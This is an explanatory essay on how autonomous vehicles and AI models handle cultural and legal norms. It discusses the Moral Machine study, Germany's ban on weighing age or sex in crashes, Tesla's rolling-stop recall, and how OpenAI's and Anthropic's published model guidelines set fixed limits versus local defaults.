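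Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They had collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, 2.3 million people made these decisions, about 17 each, and the country comparison covered the 130 countries with at least 100 responses.

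Those countries fell into three clusters. Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) lists their members:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries
- **Eastern:** Japan and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** Latin America, plus France and some places with French influence

The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Awad and colleagues found that the differences correlated with countries' institutions and cultural traits.

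These results are weak evidence for how a car should behave. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and they tended to be young men. The dilemmas also assume certainty about everyone's age and who will die, whereas a real car has uncertain sensor readings and can usually brake. Most importantly, the Moral Machine made people choose between two groups, so they couldn't say that a car should ignore age or sex. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in a 2020 study, most people chose it.

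### Germany's rule against weighing personal features

Germany has decided that one norm should stay fixed. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published rules for automated driving, one of which prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, when an accident is unavoidable. Swinburne University's *The Moral Machine* (2018) points out that this rule conflicts with participants' strong preference for sparing the young. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the prohibition binding, and the European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar one.

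The commission did allow programming that reduces the total number of injuries. The prohibition also doesn't stop a car from slowing down near a school, where children may run into the road, because slowing down prevents an emergency without requiring a choice of victim.

A learner trained on the Moral Machine's answers would break the German rule in all three clusters. The rule protects whoever the majority would sacrifice, so a poll showing that preference is no argument against it. At least on age, the rule is closer to the answers from the Eastern cluster than to those from the Western or Southern ones, so it isn't simply a Western value that other cultures resist.

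### Tesla's rolling stops

American drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody is coming. In October 2020, Tesla released software that did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, describes how it worked. The car could pass through an intersection with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometers) per hour if all seven of these conditions held:

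1. The driver had turned the function on.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was traveling below 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a clear enough view.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Tesla met with the regulator on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. A software update removed the function. The report calls the decision voluntary, though the timing suggests that the regulator had made its view clear. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues," according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022).

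Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the rolling-stop function. But it didn't report how many rolling stops its cars had made, so the lack of known crashes doesn't show how safe the stops were. The regulator didn't need a crash to act, because failing to stop can increase the risk of one. Rolling stops are also illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*.

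Tesla had a case for allowing rolling stops, because its conditions were stricter than those of many human drivers, and a driver behind who expects a rolling stop may hit a car that stops completely. But software spreads a habit much further than one driver can. If each of the recalled cars made two rolling stops a day, and the system missed a pedestrian once in a million stops, it would miss one about every nine days across the fleet. A full stop gives the system more time to detect a pedestrian it missed at first.

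Tesla's engineers wrote this function deliberately. A policy trained on human driving could learn the same habit without anyone intending it, and it would be much harder to list the conditions under which it rolled.

An agent can take an illegal custom into account without following it. A self-driving car in Pittsburgh, for example, could wait for an oncoming driver to make a Pittsburgh left but never make one itself.

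### Vehicles that cross borders

Regulators require automated vehicles to adapt to local law, which can differ from local custom. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's control, requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. A car approved in Germany must follow French rules in France, even if its hardware and software stay the same. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles require the same. In the US, the federal government regulates the vehicle, while the states write most of the traffic laws.

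A car that learned only from German drivers would not meet the requirement in France by driving as they do. Copying French drivers wouldn't guarantee compliance either, since they break some of their own traffic rules. The requirement also doesn't cover choices the law leaves open, so the company decides how long the car waits before merging or whether it waves a pedestrian across.

### What AI developers adapt and what they fix

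Developers of language models have started to publish which norms they let vary by place and which they keep fixed. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes localized versions of ChatGPT, including a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI lets localization change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of its facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer should tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

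OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets some limits that apply in every country. The models may not enable persecution or mass surveillance, for example, and may not be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion." The *Model Spec* calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds a principle about following relevant social norms. It also drops most of the detailed advice on style, because OpenAI now wants style to depend on the user's language, culture and preferences. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared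 the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, contains seven "hard constraints" that no instruction can override, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic leaves most other decisions to the model's judgment and acknowledges that what is appropriate on political or religious topics may vary between regions and cultures.

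Anthropic's reasons for fixing a rule differ from the philosophers' tests. Anthropic prefers firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. By this standard, an engineer might give a robot a fixed rule even if cultures disagree about it, because pranksters could teach the wrong thing to a robot that learns from passersby. The engineer could loosen the rule later if the robot's judgment proved reliable.

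All seven hard constraints are prohibitions, so the model can always satisfy them by refusing to act, whereas a robot has to move to follow a convention about which side to pass people on.

Anthropic also holds its model, Claude, to a standard of honesty that many people don't follow. Claude shouldn't tell white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. In taarof, the Persian system of politeness, a guest may refuse food they want. Anthropic exempts statements that both sides know aren't sincere, which arguably covers a ritual refusal between two Iranians. The exemption less clearly applies if the other person doesn't know the ritual.

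In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues object that Claude's constitution never uses the term "human rights," although an earlier version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argue that human rights law would have given the constitution an internationally legitimate basis, and that the hard constraints should cover serious human rights violations.

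None of Anthropic's seven constraints forbids the hotel robot from serving women last, though equal treatment is among the values the model should weigh. OpenAI's ban on exclusion at scale might apply if a whole hotel chain did this, but perhaps not if a single front desk did. Both companies wrote these documents mainly for language models, and limits on physical machines are only starting to appear. Under a usage policy taking effect on November 12, 2026, Anthropic requires that people be able to monitor and stop potentially dangerous autonomous equipment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. This requirement applies everywhere, but it doesn't address whom the equipment serves first.

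### Exported values and entrenched customs

People writing a fixed list in San Francisco may present their own habits as universal. An American engineer could sincerely believe that calling everyone by their first name treats them as equals, while a Korean user finds it rude. Anthropic concedes that its approach isn't fully neutral between ethical positions. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level," but choosing which rules apply in every country requires some moral judgment. A company's list also affects millions of people who had no vote on it and may have no practical alternative.

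A company that adapts its agents fully to local custom takes a side in local disagreements about that custom, even if it calls this respect for local culture. The custom an agent sees most often is usually that of the people with the most power to set it, but the local people who oppose it are part of the culture too. Customs change partly because some people refuse to follow them, and robots that copy the majority make such change harder.

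A robot that wrongly treats a harmless custom as forbidden will seem stiff or rude, but people can complain and have it changed. Wrongly adopting a custom that endangers or degrades people is more serious, partly because the people harmed are often those whose complaints carry the least weight. This difference favors a short list of fixed prohibitions against serious harm, with local defaults for manners and conventions. Customs in between, such as who gets served first, are harder to place because the harm in each encounter is small but always falls on the same people. For these customs, a developer would at least need to ask the people they disadvantage, in a setting where those people can answer freely.
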